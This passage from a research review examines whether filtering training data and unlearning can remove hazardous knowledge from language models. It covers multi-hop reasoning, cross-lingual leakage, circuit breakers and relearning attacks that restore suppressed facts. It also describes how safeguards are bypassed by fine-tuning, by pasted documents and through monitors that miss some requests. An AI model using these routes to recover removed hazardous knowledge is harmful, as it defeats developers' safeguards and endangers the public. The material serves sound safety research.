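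Shortcuts can also make knowledge harder to remove. The same paper points out that if a model has stored a combined fact separately, changing one of the single facts behind it will not change the combined one. A developer could make a model forget who Vann's closest friend was, and the model could still answer "1950" when asked what year Vann's closest friend was born.

They may also explain a challenge to the layer-by-layer account. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied real questions of two to four hops that GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. The researchers copied activations from each layer into a separate prompt and let the model continue it. If the bridge entity appeared in the continuation, the activation must have carried that information.

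In two-hop questions, the bridge became readable before the answer, as expected. For Llama 3 8B, the average was about layer 5 for the bridge and about layer 10 for the answer, which was measured at the end of the question. But in four-hop questions, the final answer became readable at about layer 4, before even the first bridge, which became readable between layers 5 and 6. A strict sequence of lookups can't produce that order. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers loosely recall many facts associated with the words of the question, and later layers select among them.

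This is a good reason to doubt that models resolve long questions one step at a time. It is less of a problem for the account of two-hop failure, since the inversion didn't occur in two-hop questions. We would also expect a shortcut to produce the answer before the bridge, and the test used real facts that may well have appeared together in training. With invented facts on separate pages, the model has no such association to recall, so it has to go through the bridge.

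### What frontier models can do without writing

The best evidence on released models comes from questions that join facts nobody would write down together. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asks, for example, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. The models had to answer immediately:

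| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. Meaningless filler placed after the question, the numbers from 1 to 300, raised the scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro. Without it, Gemini's two-hop score was 46%. Filler doesn't add layers to the network, so it probably helps by giving the model more positions at which to attempt the lookups in parallel. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt used a workaround to suppress it and says there is a small chance that hidden reasoning still inflated the scores.

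How well known the facts are also matters. When Greenblatt limited the two-hop questions to facts that seemed more prominent, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%, though Gemini 3 Pro fell to 53%. Having the facts in the prompt helps far more. Claude Opus 4.5 answered all two- and three-hop questions and more than 75% of four-hop ones correctly when it was given tables with all the facts it needed and the problem was repeated. The main difficulty is therefore retrieving stored facts in sequence, not following a chain.

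GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in the late summer of 2026, goes further. In September, Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 newly written prompts. One group of prompts asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one whose name is on the airport of a certain capital, and each version describes that capital less directly:

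| How the question identifies the capital | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. The prompt set is small and informal, but the gap is too large to be due to sampling.

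Tests on a wider range of tasks gave similar results. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that, without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 correctly answered half of the questions that take people about three minutes. The equivalent time for frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* puts Astra's figure at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. Astra did almost perfectly on ten of the existing tests, so the researchers had to add ten imaginary harder ones and assume it would fail them all. The tasks are mostly mathematics, puzzles and code, so they are only indirect evidence about combining stored facts.

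Astra's design may partly explain the improvement. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) covers reports that the model runs some of its layers repeatedly, much like the looped model that Zhang and colleagues trained. Subramani suggests that looping gives the network several chances to retrieve a memorised fact. OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater general intelligence, and Astra and Sol differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show the cause. But looping did fix this failure in a small model, so older results on silent composition may not apply to looped models.

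### Which removed conclusions are within reach?

Silent composition is most likely when the second fact is well known and the model has often used it in other contexts. The first fact can be new and obscure. Suppose a filter misses a few pages naming a famous French engineer as the maker of the Skerrow lighthouse's lens. A capable model might then tell a user where the lens's maker was born without first writing out the engineer's name, because it has often used facts about that engineer.

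With the facts reversed, the model would probably fail. If the missed pages give an obscure detail about Ruth Calder, the model may learn it well enough to answer a direct question about her. But it would have little practice recalling that detail when she is identified through someone else, so it would probably not recall it when asked about "Vann's closest friend". Hazardous technical details are more often like the one about Calder, since few pages mention them and fewer build on them. The difficulty of combining such facts gives some protection in models without looped layers, as long as no page states the combined fact and the model has to answer immediately. It gives very little if the model can write out its reasoning or if a user asks for the two facts one at a time.

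## Is it enough to remove explicit statements of a fact?

Removing explicit statements of a fact is usually not enough. A filter could delete every sentence like "Edith Vann designed the Skerrow lighthouse", but the fact might still be in the corpus in different words, in the reverse order, in Arabic, or as two permitted facts that together imply it. It might also be spread so thinly over thousands of documents that no single one states or implies it. Models learn far more from some of these forms than from others.

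### Other wordings and the reverse order

Rewording a fact does little to hide it. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that stayed close to the wording of a Wikipedia passage with natural rephrasings, and found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. Wikipedia facts tend to appear elsewhere in many wordings, which probably helps models answer the rephrased questions. Still, a filter that matches phrases instead of meaning will miss pages that teach the fact in different words.

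The order in which a fact is stated matters more, because a model can fail to answer a question that runs in the opposite direction to the text it learned from. This failure is called the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines it for a fact of the form A R B, where R is a relation. The reversed question asks for A, given B and the inverse relation R⁻¹. If the model has read "Edith Vann designed the Skerrow lighthouse", the reversed question is "Who designed the Skerrow lighthouse?" Swapping A and B isn't always valid. For example, "Vann is an engineer" doesn't imply that an engineer mentioned in a question is Vann.

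The cause seems to be word order. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which models understood inverse relations but still failed to reverse facts they had read in only one order. Training on both orders made accuracy nearly equal in the two directions.

If a filter caught only the pages that mention the lighthouse first, the model might therefore struggle to name its designer. But this effect is small in large models. When Calderon and colleagues tested GPT-5 on facts it had encoded, it recalled 82.9% when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When it could reason before answering, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. A user with a list of candidate engineers could also ask what each one designed.

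### The same fact in Arabic

A filter that works only in English leaves foreign-language pages in place. Gaber and colleagues used their invented facts to measure what such pages are worth. They trained models on equal amounts of English and Arabic, with each fact appearing 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, and fitted a line to the results:

accuracy in English = α + β_E × English exposures + β_A × Arabic exposures

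The ratio β_A / β_E is the value of an Arabic exposure relative to an English one. Averaged over both directions, it was 0.9% for a 360-million-parameter model and 5.9% for a 7-billion-parameter model. For English and Russian, it was 1.9% in the smaller model. A hundred Arabic pages therefore improved English answers about as much as one to six English pages did.

Facts transferred poorly between languages mainly because the languages used different tokens. Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in the tokens used for each word. Nothing the model learned in one copy helped it in the other, even at 7 billion parameters. When the researchers made matching tokens share half of their internal representation, the value of a foreign exposure rose to 82.7%. Replacing Arabic words with their English dictionary equivalents, while keeping Arabic word order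 and grammar, raised the value of an Arabic exposure from 0.9% to 12.6%.

This helps an English-only filter only until someone asks in Arabic. The model can learn the fact from Arabic pages and give it to anyone who asks in that language, and translating the question and answer is easy. A developer who filters and tests only in English could release a model without noticing that it can still state the fact in Arabic.

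Even the protection in English is limited. At 5.9%, 4,000 Arabic pages would be worth about 236 English ones, though this estimate is crude because it assumes a straight line and the learning curve flattens. More knowledge probably crosses between languages that share an alphabet. Gaber and colleagues cite earlier findings that a shared script is the best predictor of such transfer, and a French page would spell "Edith Vann" the same way an English one does. They did not test French themselves, or models anywhere near the size of commercial ones.

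### Premises that imply the fact

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give a formal answer to the question of what has to go. Let K be the set of facts a model holds and R a set of logical rules. The deductive closure Ω(K, R) is K plus everything that follows from it under those rules. Removing a set of facts U gets rid of a fact *k* only if

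k ∉ Ω(K ∖ U, R)

In their example, the fact to remove is that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. It can be deduced from two other facts, that her husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, so at least one of those has to be removed too. The researchers invented a family network of 100 people, with 48 rules for deducing facts from other facts. For more than half of the facts, they found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets whose removal would prevent the fact from being deduced. They tried four unlearning methods on four models. Even for a single target fact, the methods either left it deducible or erased more than 20% of the unrelated facts.

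In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) looked for a more efficient way to block the deductions, using facts from the Harry Potter novels. A model can infer that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings from the fact that both are children of Arthur and Molly. Removing "Arthur is Ron's father" blocks one route to the conclusion but leaves the route through Molly. The method searches the model for such routes, then picks the set of facts that blocks all of them and in which the model has the least total confidence. Mathematicians call this a minimum cut.

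The researchers scored the result from 0, if every route was intact, to 1, if every route was broken. With one standard unlearning method on Gemma 4 31B, removing 100 target facts alone scored 0.55. Removing every supporting fact as well raised the score to 1.0, but the model then got zero on neighbouring facts and on a reasoning test. The minimum cut scored 0.69 and left about 90% of the answers about neighbouring facts unchanged. The score measures only whether the model still knows the premises, not whether it would put them together.

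A developer who filters data before training faces the same problem with less information, since there is no finished model to search for routes to the fact. The developer could search an older model instead, but would probably miss some routes. The premises behind the fact are also often legitimate knowledge in the retained domain. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) sets an even stricter standard, requiring that the fact stay out of reach along varied reasoning paths and after deliberate attempts to recover it.

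### Paris from a list of distances

The hardest traces of a fact to filter are those that don't reveal it on their own. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran the first direct test of whether a model can assemble a missing fact from such traces. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on documents that each gave the distance or direction between a known city and a place with a label such as "City 50337". One document might put the place 16,900 km from Sydney. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, and the researchers added random errors of up to 200 km, so no single document identified the place.

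After training GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 such examples, the researchers asked it to identify City 50337, which was Paris. Across five hidden cities, it named the right one 56% of the time, without writing out its reasoning and with none of the distances in the prompt. It could also use what it had learned to answer other questions about the city. Given five dishes, four of them from nearby countries, it assigned 57% probability to the one people eat in the hidden city's country, compared with 20% for a random guess.

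The other four tasks hid different kinds of information:

| Task | What each document contained | What the model had to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | One distance or direction | Which city it was | GPT-3.5 right 56% of the time, GPT-4 much better |
| Coins | One coin flip | How biased the coin was | GPT-3.5 could tell which side a coin favoured but not whether it was fair; GPT-4 could do both |
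| Functions | A number and the function's output | The formula | GPT-3.5 wrote most of the simple formulas; GPT-4 not tried |
| Mixture of functions | Outputs of one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions were in use | GPT-3.5 poor but above the baseline, GPT-4 better |
| Parity | Whether a sum of hidden 0s and 1s was odd or even | The value of each variable | GPT-3.5 gave the right value 80% probability, GPT-4 better |

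The failures were inconsistent. GPT-3.5 could often define the function x − 1 but never x + 5, and the researchers could only guess why. When the hidden city was Ankara, the model answered Istanbul, even when it had distances to nearby Turkish cities.

The Ankara error suggests how the inference works. GPT-3.5 already had a detailed representation of Paris, including roughly how far it is from other places. Linking the new label to that representation lowers the loss on thousands of examples, so gradient updates strengthen the link. The label becomes linked to a famous city more easily than to an obscure one. The inference seems to happen during training. When the researchers put up to 200 of the documents in the prompt instead, GPT-3.5 did no better than the baseline on cities, coins or parity.

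If this explanation is right, the result is less alarming for filtering than it first looks, because the model only linked an unfamiliar name to a city it had already learned a lot about. If a filter had removed the information about Paris itself, the model would have had nothing to link the name to. Every fine-tuning document also contained a clue about one of the hidden cities, whereas in a real corpus such clues would be scattered among billions of unrelated tokens. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to infer dangerous information this way, though they note that the variety of real text could make such inferences easier as well as harder.

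### What later experiments add

Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, uses "out-of-context reasoning" for any case where a model reaches a conclusion that takes real reasoning without that reasoning appearing in its context window. That covers both the hidden city and the two-hop questions of the previous section. Newer models are clearly better at two-hop questions. The follow-ups on inference from scattered traces mostly concern behaviour. Evans describes models that learned to pick risky financial options from examples that never mentioned risk, and then called themselves risk-loving. According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), another model that learned to give 19th-century names for birds began to act as if it were living in that century.

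Other work mixes stated facts with examples. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an early case in which a model trained on text saying that a fictional chatbot, Pangolin, speaks German then answered in German when prompted as Pangolin. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies the reverse, in which a model uses facts from earlier training to explain examples it meets later. It also cites evidence that models absorb more from sources that have proved reliable, which would make clues in scientific papers count for more than clues on random web pages.

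So models pick up patterns that nobody wrote down, at least when a whole dataset supports them. None of these follow-ups tested whether a current frontier model can recover a specific fact that a filter removed from its pretraining data.

### Working the answer out on the page

Suppose a filter removes every statement of the date on which the Skerrow lighthouse was first lit. It keeps a local newspaper's remark that the lamp came on eleven days after the new harbour opened, and a shipping register that gives the harbour's opening as 3 May 1984. A model could still combine these to get 14 May 1984. If it has to answer at once, it must recall both facts and do the addition in a single pass through its layers. If it can write out its reasoning first, it can do these one at a time, and each step is easy.

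Models are weak at combining facts without writing out their reasoning, as in the two-hop experiments of Balesni and colleagues. This weakness offers little protection, because most current commercial models reason in writing by default, and anyone who downloads an open model can have it do the same. The developer of a closed model can at least use a classifier to monitor the reasoning and stop it.

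The model still has to bring the harbour into its reasoning. Calderon and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how often reasoning supplies a fact that a model doesn't seem to hold. In models built to reason, reasoning recovered 5–20% of the facts that didn't appear to be stored, compared with 40–65% of those that were stored but not directly recalled. Some of that 5–20% may be lucky guesses, or facts that the storage test missed. But the rate could be much higher for a fact whose premises the filter had kept, because the facts tested were ordinary ones from Wikipedia, which rarely follow from anything else.

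### Facts that can be derived and facts that can't

Some facts are arbitrary. If 1,024 engineers might have designed the lighthouse, and the remaining text gives no evidence for one over another, a model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of naming Vann however long it reasons, because reasoning can't supply the missing ten bits of information. Filtering can remove a fact like this, provided it also removes translations, passing mentions and any clues that narrow the list of candidates.

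Other facts follow from general principles. Suppose the filter removes every statement of how far away a ship can see the Skerrow light. If the lamp stands at height *h* above the sea and the Earth's radius is *r*, the distance to the horizon is approximately

d ≈ √(2rh)

From a lamp 40 metres up, the horizon is about 23 kilometres away. To prevent a model from calculating this distance, the filter would have to remove either the lamp's height or some school geometry.

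Procedures usually combine details that a model can infer with details that are harder to infer. A competent model can often work out the order of the steps and the reasons for them from textbook science. The settings that make a procedure succeed may be closer to arbitrary, because people found them by trial and error and no theory predicts them accurately. Filtering is probably most effective against these settings. How much protection it provides depends on how many of them a task needs and whether the user can find them by experiment.

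The benchmark results are consistent with this but don't test it. Filtered models do far worse on questions about the removed subject, in some cases no better than guessing, so removing explicit text clearly removes a lot of knowledge. But the language models in those experiments had at most about 7 billion parameters, and on the main tests they had to choose an answer without reasoning first. No one has shown that filtering also removes what a strong model could work out by reasoning before it answers. To find out, researchers would have to give a filtered model and an unfiltered one the same reasoning ability, and score questions with derivable answers separately from questions about arbitrary facts. If the filtered model caught up on the derivable answers, a developer could still use filtering for experimental details but would need another safeguard for the principles, since removing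 those would mean removing much of the domain the developer wanted to keep.

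## What does a filtered model do when it is shown the missing information?

If a filter has removed every clue to who designed the Skerrow lighthouse from the training data, the model can't work out that it was Edith Vann. But it can read her name in her obituary if a user pastes the text into the prompt or the model finds it with a search tool. Filtering limits what a model has stored much more than it limits what the model can do with text it is given.

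### The same questions with the source in view

O'Brien and colleagues tested this on their 6.9-billion-parameter models. They took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from the same collection of target-domain documents that supplied their filter's keywords, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from them. An expert was supposed to know each answer without the abstract, while a non-expert was supposed to find the question hard without it and trivial with it. They ran the test both "closed-book", with the question alone, and "open-book", with the relevant passage in the prompt.

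The filtered models did well on the open-book version, as did the unfiltered one. They could still understand text about the facts the filter had removed, probably because their training data still included most ordinary biology, which taught them the vocabulary.

This was an easy test of reading because someone had already found the right passage, and the answer was in it. A user with a real project would have to find the papers, notice where they disagree and combine details from several of them. The result shows that a filtered model can use a supplied fact, but not that it can carry out a long procedure from supplied papers. However, these models were small and had no instruction training. Current models read much better, as Greenblatt's multi-hop tests with the facts in the prompt showed.

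A harsher filter might also make a model worse at understanding text it is given. Rathi and Radford found that their medically filtered models could repeat medical words from a question but almost always used them wrongly. In an answer about red eye, one model only repeated that "a combination of factors" could cause it. A model this unfamiliar with the vocabulary might get little from a pasted medical paper. This is a guess, because the experiment gave the models questions but no documents.

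### How circuit breaking interferes with reading

O'Brien and colleagues also ran the open-book test on models that had undergone circuit breaking. This method trains a finished model until hazardous text produces internal activations at right angles to the ones it used to produce, so that later layers can no longer use them. It also penalises any change in the activations that harmless text produces, to preserve the model's other abilities.

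The method comes from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Training minimises a penalty with two parts:

penalty = c₁ × max(0, cos(h_new, h_old)) + c₂ × ‖g_new − g_old‖

*h* is the activations on a hazardous text and *g* the activations on a harmless one, each taken before and after the change. The cosine is 1 when the old and new activations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and the maximum keeps the training from pushing them apart beyond right angles. At the start, c₂ is zero and all the weight is on the hazardous text, but by the end the two parts count equally.

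Zou and colleagues designed circuit breaking to stop models from writing harmful answers, whatever trick the user tried. On Llama 3 8B, it cut the average rate of harmful answers from 38.1% to 3.8% over ten test conditions, nine of them attacks. The model's score for ordinary conversation fell only from 8.05 to 8.00 out of ten.

O'Brien and colleagues applied the same idea to target-domain biology, and it complemented filtering well. Filtered models with circuit breaking often failed to answer the open-book questions, even though the supplied abstract contained the answer. The abstract is target-domain text, so the altered layers presumably scramble it as the model processes it. The combination was also more robust than filtering alone when the prompt contained sixteen sample questions with their answers. But none of the defences, alone or together, withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning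 with supplied text.

### Does ignorance matter if the model can search?

In 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, explained that the company had considered filtering for chemical and biological weapons but decided it wasn't the right fit. Wei granted that filtering has an unusual advantage, because jailbreaks and stolen weights matter much less if a model never learned the dangerous material. But removing only the most specific information had relatively small effects on what the models could do, which agrees with the 2.9-point drop that Chen and colleagues measured. Removing enough to matter would probably also have removed a great deal of the models' ordinary biology and chemistry knowledge. Wei also expected filtering to become less useful as models do more of their own research with tools and rely less on what they learned in training.

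A commenter extended this last point to a hypothetical perfect filter, one that leaves no trace of the dangerous knowledge in the weights, doesn't weaken the model in other subjects and can't be undone by fine-tuning. An agent built on that model could still find the information on the web and reason about it. To prevent this, the developer would have to train the model not to use such material, or monitor it and step in. But a developer who could do either reliably could do the same with an unfiltered model, and wouldn't need the filter.

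This argument depends on the word "reliably", and O'Brien and colleagues argue for layers of defence because they expect each layer to fail sometimes. Classifiers that screen prompts, for example, can make successful attacks much rarer but are unlikely to stop them all. Suppose a monitor misses one hazardous request in 100, and a filtered model can answer only a fifth of the requests that get through. One hazardous request in 500 would then succeed. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a user skilled enough to get past the monitor may also be good at supplying the missing documents.

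Filtering can also make monitoring easier. An unfiltered model can produce a hazardous detail from its weights in reply to an innocent-looking question. A filtered model usually has to get that detail from a prompt or a search result, where a classifier may catch it before the model answers.

Another reply is that someone still has to find and understand the sources. O'Brien and colleagues accept that search undermines filtering where harmful information is easy to find, so filtering keeps some value where the information is obscure or scattered. In 2025 they also argued that a model with a search tool would add little in any case, since a person could use the same tool without the model.

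O'Brien (2026), in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, withdrew that argument, calling it a judgement from the chatbot era. O'Brien knows how to code and still gets enormous help from Claude agents that run experiments around the clock. Agents do work as well as supply facts, so the effort of finding and understanding sources becomes a weaker safeguard as agents improve.

Wei's post gave no measurements, so its evidence is hard to weigh. A member of the filtering study's team asked whether Anthropic had used a simple keyword list or several stages, whether it had replaced the removed pages with harmless biology, and whether it had tested the models with textbook questions or agent tasks. The answers could change the conclusion substantially. Wei didn't rule out filtering for other purposes, such as removing papers on how developers keep AI systems under control.

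### Open models without a monitor

The commenter assumes that somebody can monitor the model. In their summary for EleutherAI, O'Brien and colleagues point out that suppressing knowledge after training is only plausible where people use a model through interfaces that the developer monitors. Someone who downloads an open model can get around both the monitoring and the training that the commenter relies on, so filtering such a model is not redundant.

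But the same person can give the model any document they like. O'Brien now says that filtering alone is not enough for open models, and worries that the 2025 paper made it look more effective than it is. A robust solution would have to stop a model from learning the target domain later and from reasoning about it using information in the prompt. O'Brien thinks this needs new science, not just more of the known techniques.

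O'Brien's example of a company relying too heavily on filtering is Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company announced in October that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its most capable open-weight model. The details come from InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters. Moonshot removed cybersecurity-related data from the training corpus and from the tasks it used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. On an in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81%, which was lower than the 90.5% scored by a version without these measures but higher than its predecessor's score.

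O'Brien calls these results weak, and they are less encouraging than the biology results. This may be partly because the model could work out from the code much of what the filter removed. It had the program in front of it when looking for a flaw, and Moonshot deliberately kept the model's general programming skills.

A developer who wants to know how much a filter protects an open model should test the model with tools such as a web browser, because a closed-book test misses whatever the tools add. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, after filtering hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halving the share of several other biology datasets. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained the model on biological tasks with a web browser available, to estimate the worst that could happen after release.

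### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A developer may also want a filtered model to decline questions about the removed subject instead of making up answers. This could be difficult, because a model might need to know something about a subject to recognise it. Earlier studies found that models trained on less toxic text were worse at identifying toxic text and harder to train to respond to it properly.

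In their refusal experiment, Rathi and Radford trained models on examples that paired health questions with one-sentence refusals and everyday requests with normal answers. Only document filtering caused a clear problem, as the model refused everyday requests as well as medical ones. Removing medical tokens instead made refusals of health questions more reliable. With masking, the model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model did.

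Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model separates familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which would also explain the contrast with toxicity. An insult is harder to identify because it usually consists of words that were common in harmless training sentences. O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, from general tendencies such as rudeness, which don't depend on any particular document.

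The explanation also fits the result for masking, since a token the model has read but never predicted is only partly unfamiliar. It is less clear why the document-filtered model refused so many harmless requests. The scattered medical passages a document filter leaves behind might have made it harder for the model to tell harmless requests from those it should refuse, but the unfiltered model had read far more medicine and didn't have this problem.

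If refusal does depend on unfamiliar tokens, it may weaken once the model has trained on the missing text and the tokens have become familiar. A long pasted document might have a similar effect within a single conversation. The experiment used only short questions, so it doesn't show whether a filtered model would keep refusing when the user supplies the answer.

### Documents for trusted users

The ability to read supplied text is a weakness in an open model but can be useful in a closed one. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep the removed material in a database and let the model consult it only when working for trusted users, such as vetted biologists.

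In the lighthouse example, the general public would get a model trained without any mention of Vann, and a registered historian would get the same model with the archive attached. The developer could log each document the model opens and withdraw access at once if the historian misused it. Anyone who stole the weights would get none of the archive. Anthropic's current arrangement lacks that last advantage, because Fable and Mythos share the same weights and differ in their safeguards.

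This scheme keeps the material from untrusted users only if they can't supply it themselves, so the developer still has to screen pasted text and search results for whatever is available elsewhere. Circuit breaking would help, but it would also stop the model from using the database. O'Brien and colleagues trained it as a small set of extra parameters alongside the original ones, so a developer could in principle switch it off for trusted users. The choice of filter also matters, because a trusted doctor would get little from the database if token removal left the model unable to follow a medical paper.

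Reading a few documents at a time may also be a poor substitute for having learned a field. A member of the filtering team has therefore proposed making two models from one filtered base. More than 99% of users would get the first, which might know biology up to about the first year of a doctorate. The developer would train the other on the removed text and offer it only to people who register in advance. Storing the subject in removable parameters could serve the same purpose without a second round of training. The two-model plan works only if a filtered model can learn the missing subject from further training, and anyone who downloads an open model can try the same training.

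## Why does unlearned knowledge come back so quickly?

Common unlearning methods can stop a trained model from answering questions about the target domain. A little further training usually brings the answers back, because most of the updates suppressed the facts instead of erasing them. The newest methods resist this retraining much better, but researchers have tested them against only a few kinds of attack.

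### What the common methods do to the weights

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards. Let π_θ(x) be the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to a target-domain text x. The developer updates θ to minimise

L_GA = average of log π_θ(x)

Each update on the sentence about Edith Vann and the Skerrow lighthouse makes that sentence less likely. Nothing in the formula tells the developer when to stop, since a log-probability can fall forever, and the continuing updates damage the model's other abilities. Gradient difference limits the damage by adding ordinary training on retained-domain text:

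L_GD = −L_target + α × L_retained

Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens the push as the text becomes less likely:

L_NPO = −(2/β) × average of log σ(−β × log(π_θ(x) / π_ref(x)))

Here π_ref is the original model's probability, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With β = 1, the push starts out as strong as in gradient ascent. When the text is a tenth as likely as before, the push has dropped to 18% of its initial strength. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026) point out in *BLADE* that the push never reaches zero, so NPO has no definite end point either.

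RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, changes the model's activations. The developer picks a random direction u and a length c, and trains the activations h(t) at each token t of target-domain text toward that one vector:

L_RMU = average of Σ_t ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

Another loss term penalises changes to the activations on retained-domain text. After training, later layers receive nearly the same meaningless vector whatever the target-domain text is about. Circuit breaking is a similar method, but it only turns the activations away from their original direction.

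All these formulas measure probabilities or activations on text from the target domain, and gradient updates change whichever weights improve that measure fastest, which may not be the weights that store Vann's name.

### The split-facts test

If a model can recall unlearned facts after retraining on them, the retraining may simply have taught it those facts again. To avoid this problem, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, made Llama 3 8B unlearn 785 facts, retrained it on 628 of them, and tested it on the other 157.

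The test works only if the facts are independent. You can't work out the year of one historical event from the year of another, so if unlearning had erased both, retraining on the first would not help with the second. Any improvement on held-out questions must come from something still in the weights. To check this, Deeb and Roger invented random birthdays and gave the same retraining to a model that had never learned any of them. That model's accuracy on the held-out birthdays was at most 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing.

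They also define erasure exactly. Let Y be the true answer to a question and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights after a perfect unlearning would be no different.

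By this standard, the unlearning methods of 2024 failed. Deeb and Roger retrained the unlearned model and the original in the same way, then divided the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts by the original's. For facts learned in pretraining, the ratio was at least 88% for gradient difference, for RMU, and for a method that trains the model on wrong answers. With RMU, retraining recovered the years of historical events even when the unlearning had been harsh enough to ruin the model's performance on retained subjects. The 88% slightly overstates the attack's success because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60%, a ratio of 88% would mean the unlearned model scored 53%, and its margin over guessing would be about four-fifths of the original's.

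The result was different for the invented birthdays, which the researchers first had to teach by fine-tuning. For gradient difference and the wrong-answer method, the ratio fell below 35%. Facts added late in training seem easier to remove. This is a reason to be careful with TOFU, a popular unlearning benchmark about invented authors, because models learn its facts by fine-tuning too.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, ran the same test on Llama 3.1 8B. In this table, the first number in each pair is accuracy on the unlearned questions and the second is accuracy on the held-out ones after retraining. The last column is the range of scores on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, across the three unlearned subjects:

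| Method | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | Years of events | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0% | 57.6% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| RMU | 26.7 → 49.8% | 28.7 → 54.6% | 33.0 → 64.3% | 45.5–56.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9 → 58.8% | 27.3 → 55.8% | 27.0 → 51.5% | 58.7–61.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 22.1 → 29.7% | 20.2 → 37.2% | 32.7 → 39.4% | 64.6–65.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 22.8 → 26.4% | 25.9 → 31.6% | 25.9 → 30.9% | 63.8–64.7% |

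MLP Breaking resembles circuit breaking but acts on the outputs of the network's feed-forward layers, where models are thought to store many facts. CIR and MCU keep unlearning away from the directions that texts in the target domain share most strongly. RMU still fails the test badly. The combination in the last row leaves only 4% to 20% of the model's original margin over guessing, depending on the subject.

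### One switch for a thousand facts

Suppose a model holds 1,000 facts and chooses among four possible answers to each question. It gives every right answer a score of 4 and every wrong one a score of 0. To turn scores into probabilities, it raises *e* to each score and divides by the total, so each right answer gets a probability of e⁴ / (e⁴ + 3), or about 95%.

One way to unlearn these facts is to add a shared direction that subtracts 6 from the score of whichever answer the stored fact supports. The probability of each right answer falls to about 4%, but all 1,000 stored scores are still there. If somebody retrains the model on ten of the facts, the training on all ten shrinks the same suppressing direction toward zero. Once it is gone, the other 990 answers also return to 95%, although the training text never mentioned them.

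Suppose unlearning had instead reset each score to 0, so that every right answer had a probability of 25%. Retraining on ten facts would then restore only those ten and leave the other 990 at 25%. At 100 exposures per fact, restoring all 1,000 facts would take 100,000 exposures, compared with at most 1,000 exposures to remove the shared switch.

In a real model, it is hard to see whether unlearning has erased knowledge or only switched it off. For *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) therefore used two-layer networks that learn to recognise logical clauses, because researchers can see which neurons in them detect which clause. After gradient ascent had made a network stop recognising a chosen clause, the weights for that clause still pointed in almost exactly the same direction as before.

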